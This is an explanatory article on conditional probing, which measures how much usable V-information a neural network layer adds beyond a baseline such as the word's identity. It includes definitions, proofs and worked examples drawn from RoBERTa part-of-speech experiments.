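# Conditional probing: measuring what a neural representation adds beyond a baseline

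## Probes, baselines and usable information

Conditional probing measures how much one layer of a neural network adds to the prediction of a property, such as a word's part of speech, beyond what a baseline already provides. The baseline is a simpler source of information, usually the word itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for neural language models in *Conditional probing*. It is a form of probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property from the vectors inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched the layers of language models for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They also warn that researchers must still consider carefully what they can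 conclude from the presence of information in a network, and conditional probing addresses part of that problem.

### Layers, types and tokens

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers), then revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model and one of the two that Hewitt and colleagues studied, has an input layer and twelve layers above it. The input layer, or layer zero, gives each word a fixed vector, so "record" has the same vector in "a world record" and in "to record a song". (The model splits some words into several pieces, and Hewitt and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces.) The twelve upper layers are contextual, meaning that each mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the two occurrences of "record" get different vectors. The vector that a layer computes for an input X, or for one word in it,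 is called a representation and written φ(X).

A word's contextual vectors differ greatly from one occurrence to the next. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined three models and found that a single fixed vector per word explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual vectors. Vectors for two occurrences of the same word are still more alike than vectors for two different words, though less so in the upper layers. The vectors above layer zero therefore retain some information about the word's identity.

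Linguists distinguish a word type, the entry in the dictionary, from a word token, one occurrence in a text. "The dog chased the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) now prefer "word instance" to "word token" in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, because "token" has come to mean the pieces a model splits its text into. Probing papers mostly keep the older term. Layer zero has one vector for each type, while a contextual layer has one for each token.

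### Training and scoring a probe

A probing experiment starts from text in which every word carries a label, for instance one of the 17 coarse parts of speech in the Universal Dependencies scheme. The researcher runs the network over the text and keeps the vector that the chosen layer computes for each word. The network itself does not change. Training adjusts only the probe, a classifier whose input is the vector and whose output is a probability for each possible label. The researcher picks the probe from a set fixed in advance, the probe family V. Hewitt and colleagues use one of the simplest:

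softmax(Wφ(X) + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn the representation into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts W and b in small, repeated steps to find the values that best predict the training labels. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on, because a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training text.

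Accuracy is the share of words for which the probe's most probable label is correct. Log loss uses more of the probe's output. For each word, it is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label, and the score is the average over all words, in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits.

Two probes can have the same accuracy but very different log loss, where lower is better. Suppose both predict "noun" for an occurrence of "record", one with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.95, and each assigns the remaining probability to "verb". If the word is a noun, both are right, with losses of 0.86 and 0.07 bits. If it is a verb, both are wrong, with losses of 1.15 and 4.32 bits, which is why an overconfident probe does badly on this measure.

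### Why a raw score needs a baseline

In the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues, a probe on RoBERTa's fourth layer gives the right part of speech for 97.6% of words. Most of that accuracy comes from knowing which word it is, since a probe on layer zero, which has no access to context, already reaches 90.8%. The log loss is 0.117 bits for the fourth-layer probe and 0.336 bits for the layer-zero probe. The fourth-layer accuracy alone is therefore not good evidence that the network has worked out much English grammar by that layer.

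This is because most English words have only one possible part-of-speech tag, and most of the others have one tag that is far more frequent than the rest. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, report that 85 to 86% of word types in two standard English collections take only one tag. The remaining types are common words, so between 55 and 67% of running tokens belong to a type with more than one possible tag; "back" alone can be six different parts of speech. Even so, a program that ignores the sentence and always picks a word's most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time on newspaper text. Human annotators reach about 97%, which leaves only about five percentage points for context to add.

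A probe on layer zero has much the same limitation as that program. It receives the same vector for every occurrence of a word type and must return the same probabilities, so at best it can match how often the type takes each tag. Hewitt's blog post accompanying the paper, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. The probe assigns the usual tag to both and gets one wrong.

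The same pattern appears in other languages. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) probed for part of speech in eleven languages, using BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, and fastText, which supplies one fixed vector per word type. For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 with the fastText vector and 0.23 with BERT's contextual vector. For Korean, the figures were 3.04, 0.60 and 0.33. In six of the eleven languages, BERT's vectors gave no improvement over fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues used deeper probes than the linear one above, so their figures do not match those for RoBERTa. They concluded that part of speech is not a very informative property to probe for.

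The difficulty also arises for properties unrelated to grammar. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes separated unsafe prompts from safe ones in four models with an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt ranks above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt, with no neural network, reached 0.728. On a second set of prompts by other writers, the probes' lead over this classifier shrank to 0.03 in one of the models. The words alone therefore accounted for a good part of a result that would have looked like a discovery about the network without this baseline.

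A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn to compute for itself any property that the input determines, and its accuracy then reflects its own computation as much as the network's. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect test questions in a model's training data, draws the usual conclusion that accuracy is uninformative until the researcher declares a baseline or another control. Some researchers use control tasks, which test how well the same probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Conditional probing keeps the real labels and measures what the representation adds beyond the baseline.

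### Usable information

A claim that a layer "adds information" needs a definition of information. The standard measure, Claude Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. It is unsuitable here because it puts no limit on the computation needed to get from X to Y. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with an analyst who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, the analyst could break the code. So as long as the encrypted text determines the plain text, both carry the same Shannon information about, say, the topic of the messages, and decryption adds none. Yet a simple probe based on which words occur can predict the topic from the plain text, while it does hardly better than chance on the encrypted text.

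By the data-processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. Computation can therefore preserve or destroy Shannon information about Y, but cannot increase it.

Every layer of a network is a function of the sentence, so no layer can hold more Shannon information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, no information is lost, and all the contextual layers hold the same amount. Hewitt and colleagues point out that, by this measure, assigning each sentence a unique arbitrary integer would be as informative as BERT.

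Different inputs seem nearly always to get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts end in the same vector is zero. Billions of comparisons on six models found no such pair. The theorem doesn't cover RoBERTa, which has a different design, but the result makes the assumption look safe.

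Xu and colleagues solve the problem by writing the limit on computation into the definition. One fixes a family V of permitted prediction functions first, and then asks how well the best of them can do. For a label Y and a representation R, the V-entropy is

H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](y)]

Here f[r](y) is the probability that the function f gives to the label y when its input is the vector r, E is the average over the whole population of words and labels, and inf stands for the lowest value that the functions in V can reach or approach. In other words, V-entropy is the expected log loss of the best probe in the family. (With natural logarithms the same quantity comes out in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) H_V(Y), with no R, is the corresponding figure when the input carries no information, so that a probe can rely only on how common each label is overall. The V-information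 from R to Y is the difference between the two:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

The definition requires only that a probe in V be able to ignore its input. A linear probe can do so because training can set the weights in W to zero. This requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information, which also counts information in encrypted messages.

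For example, suppose the intercepted messages cover two equally common topics, so that H_V(Y) is 1 bit, and let V be the set of linear probes. On the encrypted text, the best linear probe can do no better than assign each topic probability 0.5, so its loss is also 1 bit and the V-information is zero. On the plain text, suppose the best probe assigns probability 0.9 to one topic for each message and that topic is correct 90% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so decryption raises the V-information from zero to about 0.53 bits.

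Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies V-information to testing datasets, says more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but V-information is a different quantity and need not obey it. This is useful for probing because a network's layers make the information in a sentence more usable, roughly as decryption does for a message, and V-information can measure that change relative to the researcher's chosen family of probes.

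Training a probe on log loss searches for the best function in V, and the trained probe's loss on fresh text estimates V-entropy. The 0.336 and 0.117 bits for RoBERTa's layer zero and fourth layer are two such estimates. H_V(Y) is the same for both layers and cancels in the subtraction, so the fourth layer has about 0.219 bits more V-information about part of speech than layer zero.

However, that figure measures only the net change from the input vector to the fourth layer. The layer may have lost some of the input vector's information and gained more than that from context, and the subtraction cannot separate the loss from the gain. If the loss were larger, a layer would score below the baseline even though it held information about ambiguous words that no input vector contains. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compare a probe that has only the baseline with a probe that has both the baseline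 and the layer, to measure what the layer adds.

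## How conditional probing works

Before 2021, researchers compared a probe with a baseline by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, a procedure Hewitt and colleagues named baselined probing. Conditional probing keeps the subtraction but changes the input to one of the two probes.

### Baselined probing

Let Perf(R) stand for the score that a probe reaches on held-out text when its input is R. The baselined score of a layer is

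Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Perf can be any measure on which higher is better, such as accuracy. Lower log loss is better, so Perf uses its negative, and the score in bits is the baseline probe's loss minus the layer probe's loss. For example, RoBERTa's fourth layer has a baselined score of 0.219 bits, or 6.8 points of accuracy, relative to layer zero.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this kind of subtraction to compare networks trained on different tasks, such as translating a sentence or predicting the next word. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, which are 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They reported each network's accuracy in points above a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label, which got 71.6% of supertags right. They also probed an untrained network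 with random weights. When the probes were trained on all the labelled text, this network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. Subtracting the first baseline's accuracy removes what the word alone predicts, while subtracting the untrained network's accuracy removes what a probe can achieve before the network has learned anything.

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt distinguishes two purposes of a baseline. It can show how hard a property is to predict by simple means, and it can identify information that the researcher wants to exclude from the score. Baselined probing suits the first purpose, but it serves the second only if a probe can read from the layer everything it could read from the baseline.

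### Conditional probing

For a word-level property such as part of speech, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the network over the labelled text and store two vectors for each word: the baseline vector B and the layer's vector φ(X).
2. Join the two vectors end to end to form [B; φ(X)]. RoBERTa-base has 768 numbers in each vector, so the joined vector has 1,536. Make a second version, [B; 0], with 768 zeros in place of φ(X).
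3. Train one probe on the joined vectors and another on the zero-filled ones, using the same probe family, words and labels.
4. Score both probes on held-out text.
5. Subtract the second score from the first.

The result is the conditional score:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

With log loss as the measure, the first probe's loss estimates H_V(Y|B,φ) and the second's estimates H_V(Y|B). The score in bits therefore estimates the conditional V-information,

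I_V(φ→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ)

Accuracy fits the same procedure, but the result is then a number of percentage points and no longer an estimate of information.

To see why the joined input helps, split the weight matrix of a linear probe into the part that multiplies B and the part that multiplies φ(X):

softmax(W_B B + W_φ φ(X) + b)

Each label's score is the sum of a contribution from the baseline and one from the layer. For the word "record", W_B B can favour "noun" by a margin that reflects how often the word is a noun, and W_φ φ(X) can strengthen or reverse that preference according to the context, so the layer has to supply only the adjustment. The second probe also has B, so the subtraction removes whatever B can predict alone.

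For a property of a whole sentence, such as sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues average the sentence's word vectors before applying the weights. They also note that the joined input does not depend on how the researcher scores the probes, so it would work equally well with minimum description length probing, which counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe.

### The zero placeholder

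The zeros take the place of the missing layer and keep the two inputs at the same length. They don't affect what a linear probe can compute, because W_φ times a zero vector is always zero. This leaves softmax(W_B B + b), the formula for a probe on B alone.

Any other constant vector would work in place of zero. If the second half is the same vector a for every word, W_φ a is also the same for every word, so it only adds a constant to b, which training can adjust anyway. The same holds for a probe with several layers if its first layer has trainable weights and a bias. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe the choice of zero as arbitrary and allow a probe on B alone instead, which is what Hewitt's blog post uses.

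The two probes take inputs of equal length, but they are not equally flexible. With 17 parts of speech, each probe has 26,112 weights, but half of the second probe's weights only ever multiply zeros. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) make this point about image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. They ask whether routing signals, which record how an image passed through the parts of a network, help predict when the classifier is wrong. They compare probes on (O, 0) and (O, R), where the baseline O is the classifier's output, such as its confidence, and R is the routing signal.

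In one constructed example, O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and R is O². The classifier is right with probability 0.5 when O is 0 and about 0.73 when O is −1 or 1. A linear probe on O alone gets nothing useful from it, because −1 and 1 require the same prediction, but any nonzero weight on O shifts their predictions in opposite directions. With R added, a linear probe can match the true probabilities exactly, which reduces its expected loss by 0.0257 nats, or about 0.037 bits. R still adds no Shannon information, because O determines R.

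Such a gain would mislead Liang and colleagues, who want to know whether routing contains information about errors that the outputs lack. It counts as a real gain in V-information, because squaring has made something usable that a linear probe could not use before. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, explains conditional usable information as the further uncertainty that a decrypted document removes for a reader who already has the encrypted one. Conditional probing therefore always measures what a layer adds for probes in V. When the baseline B is RoBERTa's layer zero, the score can include both sorts of gain, because an upper layer has information about neighbouring words that B lacks entirely and may also present information about the word itself in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

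Extra weights should make no difference if they add no usable information. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by using layer zero (B) for both halves of the input. The loss for part of speech was 0.335 bits, compared with 0.336 for a single copy. This is expected for a linear probe because W₁B + W₂B equals (W₁ + W₂)B, so a single matrix can compute the same result as two.

### When the two scores disagree

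Hewitt's blog post shows how far apart the two scores can be, using the sentence in which "record" is once a noun and once a verb. The baseline probe gets one tag in four wrong and scores 75%. Hewitt then imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where it differs from the most common one for that word type, and is a zero vector everywhere else. A probe on this representation scores 25%.

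The conditional score is +25 points, because a probe that reads both inputs gets every tag right, using the baseline to predict the usual tags and the representation to predict the unusual one. The baselined score is −50 points, which on its own would lead a researcher to conclude that the representation adds nothing of interest.

The 25% figure is based on the probe getting every zero-vector word wrong. A real probe would predict the most common tag for those words and sometimes be right. A small example, measured in bits, accounts for these predictions and still gives opposite signs.

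Suppose a language has only three word types, all equally frequent. "Table" is always a noun, "sleep" is always a verb, and "record" is a noun three quarters of the time and a verb otherwise. In a typical sample of twelve tokens, "table" appears four times as a noun, "sleep" four times as a verb, and "record" three times as a noun and once as a verb. The baseline B identifies the word type. The representation φ is 1 when a token's part-of-speech tag is not the usual one for its type and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for only one of the twelve tokens, the verb "record".

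With B alone, only the label of "record" is uncertain. Its labels split three quarters to one quarter, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The word makes up a third of the tokens, so H_V(Y|B) is 0.27 bits. With φ alone, a flag of 1 always means a verb. The other eleven tokens have a flag of 0, and seven are nouns and four are verbs. That split has an entropy of 0.95 bits and applies to eleven twelfths of the tokens, so H_V(Y|φ) is 0.87 bits. With both inputs, no uncertainty remains.

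| Input to the probe | Best accuracy | Lowest expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 0.98 |
| B | 92% | 0.27 |
| φ | 67% | 0.87 |
| B and φ | 100% | 0 |

The baselined score is 0.27 − 0.87 = −0.60 bits, and the conditional score is 0.27 − 0 = +0.27 bits. In accuracy, the scores are −25 points and about +8 points. (A linear probe only approaches a loss of 0 as its weights grow, because softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 1.)

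By itself, φ lowers the uncertainty by only 0.11 bits, from 0.98 to 0.87, but it lowers it by 0.27 bits when added to B. A flag of 0 is of little use to a probe that has no access to the word type, but a probe that also has B can use the flag to tell that an occurrence of "record" is a noun. The conditional score therefore includes whatever becomes predictable only from φ and B together, as well as the information φ provides by itself that B lacks.

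The example also depends on the probe family. "Record" is the only ambiguous word in it, so a single weight on the flag can turn a noun into a verb. If the example also included "run", and "run" were usually a verb, a flag of 1 should push "record" towards verb and "run" towards noun. A linear probe has to push both in the same direction, so its loss on B and φ together could no longer approach 0. A probe that can combine its inputs in more complex ways could still bring the loss close to 0. The representation in Hewitt's illustration does not have this problem because it encodes the unusual tag itself.

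### The identity linking the two scores

The two scores differ by a quantity that has a meaning of its own. To find it, take the conditional score in bits, then subtract and add H_V(Y|φ):

H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ) = [H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ)] + [H_V(Y|φ) − H_V(Y|B,φ)]

The first bracket is the baselined score. The second is the fall in V-entropy when a probe that already has the layer also receives the baseline, which is conditional V-information with B and φ in exchanged roles. Hence

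conditional score = baselined score + I_V(B→Y|φ)

In the three-word language, this reads 0.27 = −0.60 + 0.87.

The last term measures how much the baseline adds to what a probe can read from the layer. The layer may have discarded this information, as the flag φ does when it takes the same value for "table" and "sleep". Or the layer may still determine which word it came from, but in a form that no probe in V can read. The term does not distinguish between these cases. In real networks the second seems more likely, given what Nikolaou and colleagues proved about GPT-style models.

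With Shannon information, the last term is zero whenever the baseline is a function of the representation, as Pimentel and colleagues prove. One such baseline is the word type recovered from a contextual vector. The representation then already contains everything the baseline could add, so subtracting the baseline's mutual information from the representation's gives the conditional mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues observe that the resulting experiment trains the same two probes as baselined probing, even though it is written in conditional notation. The equality no longer holds in general for a restricted family V, because a linear probe, for example, may fail to recover the word type from a representation that fully determines it. Supplying B then improves the probe's predictions.

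Because V-information is never negative, the conditional score is never below the baselined score when both use the best probes in V and unlimited text to score them on. The two are equal when the baseline adds nothing to the layer. In practice, the measured conditional score can be lower because text is limited and training is imperfect. On RoBERTa's fourth layer, it is higher for part of speech, at about 0.23 bits compared with 0.22 for the baselined score.

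Rearranged, the identity separates the gain from the loss that baselined probing lumps together:

baselined score = I_V(φ→Y|B) − I_V(B→Y|φ)

Measuring both terms requires three probes, one on B, one on φ and one on the two joined. The loss is how much better the joined probe performs than the probe on φ. If the baselined score falls from one layer to the next, the later layer may add less from context, or it may add just as much while the word's identity has become harder to read. The conditional score falls only if the later layer adds less from context.

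The same relation holds when the property is a number and not a category. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, derives the conditional score for a probe whose prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its best guess. With a variance of one half, the log loss in nats equals the squared error plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. Dividing by the variance of the property turns each score into a difference in R², the share of that variance for which the predictions account:

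conditional score = R²(B,φ) − R²(B)

baselined score = R²(φ) − R²(B)

Garg describes the gap R²(B,φ) − R²(φ) as information about the property that the baseline carries and the representation has discarded. This description is exact for the best possible predictors. With linear probes, the gap also includes information that the representation still contains but a linear probe cannot extract.

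## The mathematics of conditional V-information

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a probe with one input. Conditional probing uses two inputs, the baseline B and the representation φ, so Hewitt and colleagues extended the definitions to any number of inputs. Under the new definitions, the conditional score for the best probes in V is guaranteed never to be negative, but only if V meets a condition that some plausible probe families fail.

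### The null input

H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that a probe can reach with no information about the word. To define what a probe predicts in that case, Xu and colleagues add a symbol, ∅, that stands for a missing input. Each function in V accepts either an actual value x or ∅, and H_V(Y) is calculated with the input always set to ∅. They also require "optional ignorance", which means that if some function in V can output a probability distribution P, then V must contain a function that outputs P for every x and for ∅. A probe that has the input can therefore always do at least as well as one without it.

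With two inputs, each needs its own null symbol, and the theory must specify how the functions in V behave when B, φ, or both are missing. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 such cases (1,023 for ten inputs), and each needs its own version of optional ignorance. Hewitt and colleagues also object to ∅ itself, because a real probe is a function of vectors and ∅ is not a vector.

The null symbol works well enough when only one input can be missing. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much a description of a person helps to predict that person's ratings. The predictor always receives the item being rated, and only the description can be ∅. The same arrangement could define I_V(φ→Y|B), with B always present, but not H_V(Y), which requires both inputs to be missing.

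### The definitions

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the inputs. Conditional probing has two, X₁ = B and X₂ = φ. Hewitt and colleagues split the inputs into a known set C, which the probe receives, and an unknown set C̄, which they replace with a constant ā. Since ā is the same for every word, it provides no information about the label. The zeros in [B; 0] are one such constant.

A set V of functions from (x₁, …, xₙ) to probability distributions over labels is a multivariable predictive family if it meets the following condition for every way of splitting the inputs. For every f in V and every constant ā, V also contains a function f′ such that

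f′(c, c̄) = f(c, ā) for all c and all c̄

Here c and c̄ are values of the known and unknown inputs. This condition is the new form of optional ignorance. If a probe can make certain predictions with a constant in the unknown slots, V must contain a probe that makes the same predictions whatever values fill those slots. The condition still covers every split, but one formula now expresses all the cases without ∅.

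The V-entropy of Y given the known set is

H_V(Y|C) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(c, ā)[y]]

where f(c, ā)[y] is the probability that f gives to the correct label y. The conditional V-information from an input X_ℓ is the fall in V-entropy when X_ℓ moves from the unknown set to the known set:

I_V(X_ℓ→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C ∪ {X_ℓ})

Conditional probing estimates this quantity when C contains only B and X_ℓ is φ. If C is empty, the quantity is ordinary V-information.

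For any such family, the choice of ā does not affect the V-entropy, because f′ has the same loss with any other constant as f has with ā.

### Probes that can and cannot ignore an input

A linear probe satisfies optional ignorance if training can change all its weights, because adding W_φ ā to b and then setting W_φ to zero turns f into f′. The same adjustment works for the first layer of a deeper probe.

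*RORA* (2024), which evaluates written explanations of answers, builds a smaller family of predictors that must ignore features that leak the answer. Optional ignorance guarantees that this smaller family is still valid.

Hewitt and colleagues give the counterexample of a network whose first layer is frozen at random weights. This layer mixes X₁ and X₂ before they reach any trainable weights, so the later layers cannot simply ignore X₁ and use X₂.

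For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, each recorded as −1 or 1, and let the label Y be the result of the first flip. The frozen layer outputs the sum X₁ + X₂, and a trainable layer turns that sum into probabilities. When a constant 0 replaces X₂, the sum is X₁, and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to 0. With the real X₂, the sum is 2, 0 or −2. It is 0 half the time, and then either label is equally likely, so the expected loss cannot fall below 0.5 bits. By the definition, X₂ contributes −0.5 bits, because the probe cannot discard it even though it is irrelevant to the label.

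The example also exposes a slip in the condition as Hewitt and colleagues print it, which *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* repeats. The printed formula allows a different f′ for each value of c. The frozen-layer network would therefore satisfy the printed condition, because a constant function can match f at any single point, and the network can produce any constant output it needs by setting its trainable weight to zero and adjusting its bias. The paper's explanation and proofs need a single f′ that works for all c, as in the version above.

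A model with frozen weights can still meet the definition if its trainable layers can undo the way the frozen ones mix the inputs. For instance, if the frozen layer is an invertible matrix and the next layer is linear, training can reverse the matrix and then ignore either input. *Data Checklist* states that fine-tuned models meet the definition if they have no frozen parameters.

Freezing RoBERTa's weights during probing does not violate the condition, because the network computes B and φ before the probe receives them, so its weights are not part of V. Shrinking the joined vector with a fixed random projection could violate it, because the projection might mix the two halves irreversibly. Projecting B and φ separately would avoid this problem, but the experiment would then measure the information in the projected vectors.

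### Three properties and their proofs

Hewitt and colleagues prove three properties for any multivariable predictive family. The proofs below use B and φ, but they work for any known set and any additional input.

**Monotonicity.** If every function in a family U is also in V, then H_V(Y|B) ≤ H_U(Y|B).

V-entropy is the lowest loss that the functions in a family can reach or approach. V contains all the functions in U, so its lowest loss cannot be higher than U's.

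Enlarging the family V never raises V-entropy, but it can raise or lower conditional V-information, because it may reduce H_V(Y|B) by more or less than it reduces H_V(Y|B,φ). In the routing example of Liang and colleagues, the squared signal adds about 0.037 bits for a linear probe but nothing for a family that can square the baseline itself.

**Non-negativity.** I_V(φ→Y|B) ≥ 0.

1. Take any f in V, and let L be its expected loss when it receives B and the constant ā.
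2. By optional ignorance, V contains an f′ that makes the same predictions from B whatever is in the φ slot.
3. Put the real φ in that slot. The expected loss of f′ is still L.
4. Every loss that a probe can reach with B alone is therefore also within reach with B and φ, so H_V(Y|B,φ) ≤ H_V(Y|B).

The frozen-layer network fails at step 2.

**Independence.** If φ is independent of the pair (Y, B), then I_V(φ→Y|B) = 0.

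1. Take any f in V and give it B and the real φ. Because φ is independent of Y and B together, one can compute the expected loss in two stages: hold φ at one value r and average over B and Y, then average over the values of r.
2. While φ is held at r, it is just a constant in the φ slot. The average loss at this stage is therefore at least H_V(Y|B), whatever the value of r.
3. Averaging over r cannot bring the result below H_V(Y|B). This is true for every f, so H_V(Y|B,φ) ≥ H_V(Y|B).
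4. Non-negativity gives the opposite inequality. The two entropies are equal and their difference is zero.

φ can add information about Y beyond B even when it is independent of Y and, separately, of B. Suppose B and φ are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. If V contains every function, φ therefore adds a full bit once the probe has B.

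### Adding information in two steps

The definitions also imply that the information from B and the further information from φ add up to the information from both. Written out, the sum is

I_V(B→Y) + I_V(φ→Y|B) = [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B)] + [H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ)]

The two middle terms cancel, leaving H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B,φ), the V-information from B and φ together. The cancellation requires the same family V throughout. If a researcher measured what B provides with a linear probe and what φ adds with a deeper one, the two values of H_V(Y|B) would differ and the sum would no longer equal this quantity.

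Starting with φ gives the same total:

I_V(B→Y) + I_V(φ→Y|B) = I_V(φ→Y) + I_V(B→Y|φ)

In the three-word language of the previous section, B provides 0.71 bits and φ then adds 0.27. If φ comes first, it provides 0.11 bits and B then adds 0.87. Both sums are 0.98 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty. Subtracting I_V(B→Y) from both sides of the equation gives the identity that links the conditional and baselined scores.

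Two representations can provide equal amounts of information about a property without providing the same information. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) therefore compare representations using both conditional terms. They count two representations as functionally similar, for a given property and family, only if neither adds anything to the other. A baselined score of zero doesn't guarantee this, because it also occurs when each adds the same positive amount to the other.

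### Agreement with the one-variable theory

With a single input, the new definitions give the same values as those of Xu and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues prove this by converting each kind of predictive family into the other.

Replacing each function f in a family of the older kind with two functions of x alone removes the null symbol. One matches f on real inputs, which preserves the predictions behind H_V(Y|X). The other ignores x and always outputs f[∅], which preserves those behind H_V(Y). The extra functions cannot lower either entropy, because the older form of optional ignorance already guaranteed that the family contained equivalent ones.

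In the opposite direction, Hewitt and colleagues leave each function's outputs on real inputs unchanged and define its output at ∅ using a function in V that ignores x. They also add a constant function for each distribution that a function in V can output, so that the resulting family satisfies the older condition. Both entropies and the V-information again stay the same. Anything Xu and colleagues proved about these quantities for one input therefore remains true under the new definitions.

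### Comparison with Shannon's measure

Shannon's theory has a conditional quantity of its own, the conditional mutual information I(φ;Y|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,φ). It equals the conditional V-information when V contains every possible function. To see why, consider one particular value of the inputs, and let p be the true distribution of labels for it. A probe that predicts the distribution q has an expected log loss of

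H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the Shannon entropy of p. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p; it is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If V contains every function, one of them outputs the true distribution for every input, so all the divergences are zero and V-entropy equals Shannon's conditional entropy. This holds both with B alone and with B and φ, so the difference between the two V-entropies, which is conditional V-information, equals Shannon's conditional mutual information.

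A restricted family usually cannot match the true distribution at every input. A linear probe, for example, has to use the same W and b for all inputs. Only some of Shannon's rules still hold under this restriction.

| Property | Shannon's conditional mutual information | Conditional V-information, restricted V |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Yes | Yes |
| Zero if φ is independent of (Y, B) | Yes | Yes |
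| The two-step sum holds | Yes | Yes |
| A value of zero proves that φ and Y are independent given B | Yes | No |
| Processing φ can increase it | No | Yes |
| Swapping φ and Y leaves it unchanged | Yes | No |

One example shows all three differences. Let φ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Y be 1 when φ is 0 and 0 otherwise, and let B be independent of both. Since φ determines Y, the Shannon conditional mutual information is the full entropy of Y, 0.92 bits. But φ doesn't help a linear probe predict Y, for the same reason as in the routing example of Liang and colleagues, so the conditional V-information is zero.

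Replacing φ with φ² lets the same family predict Y arbitrarily closely, and the value rises from zero to 0.92 bits. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for Shannon information, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) extends the rule to random processing.

The last row exchanges the roles of φ and Y. A linear softmax probe can predict φ from Y about as well as any function can. When Y implies that φ is 0, no uncertainty remains, and otherwise −1 and 1 are equally likely. The uncertainty about φ falls from 1.58 bits to 0.67, so the V-information from Y to φ is 0.92 bits, while from φ to Y it is zero. The notation has an arrow because the direction matters.

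Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the family is limited to fast computations, the input of such a function would provide far more information about the output than the output would about the input.

Shannon information is symmetric because joint entropy can be split in either order, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). V-entropy has no equivalent rule in general, because a probe from vectors to labels and a probe from labels to vectors belong to different families. The two-step sum doesn't need this rule. *Predictability maximization and the origins of word order harmony* (2024) explains that, for Shannon information, two inputs can contribute to the prediction of Y in either order and reach the same total. V-information keeps this order independence because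 Y is the target at every step.

### Numerical properties and R²

For a property that is a number, such as a word's position in its sentence, the previous section gave the conditional score as a gain in R². To derive that form, take the bell-curve probe with mean m and a fixed variance of one half. Its loss in nats is

−ln f(y) = (y − m)² + ½ ln π

Write MSE(R) for the lowest mean squared error that a probe in V can reach from the input R. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

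I_V(φ→Y|B) = MSE(B) − MSE(B,φ)

Since R²(R) is 1 − MSE(R)/Var(Y), this equals

Var(Y) × [R²(B,φ) − R²(B)]

Xu and colleagues proved this result for one input and no baseline. If Y is a vector, the sum of the variances of its components replaces Var(Y). If the fixed variance has a different value σ², the right-hand side is divided by 2σ².

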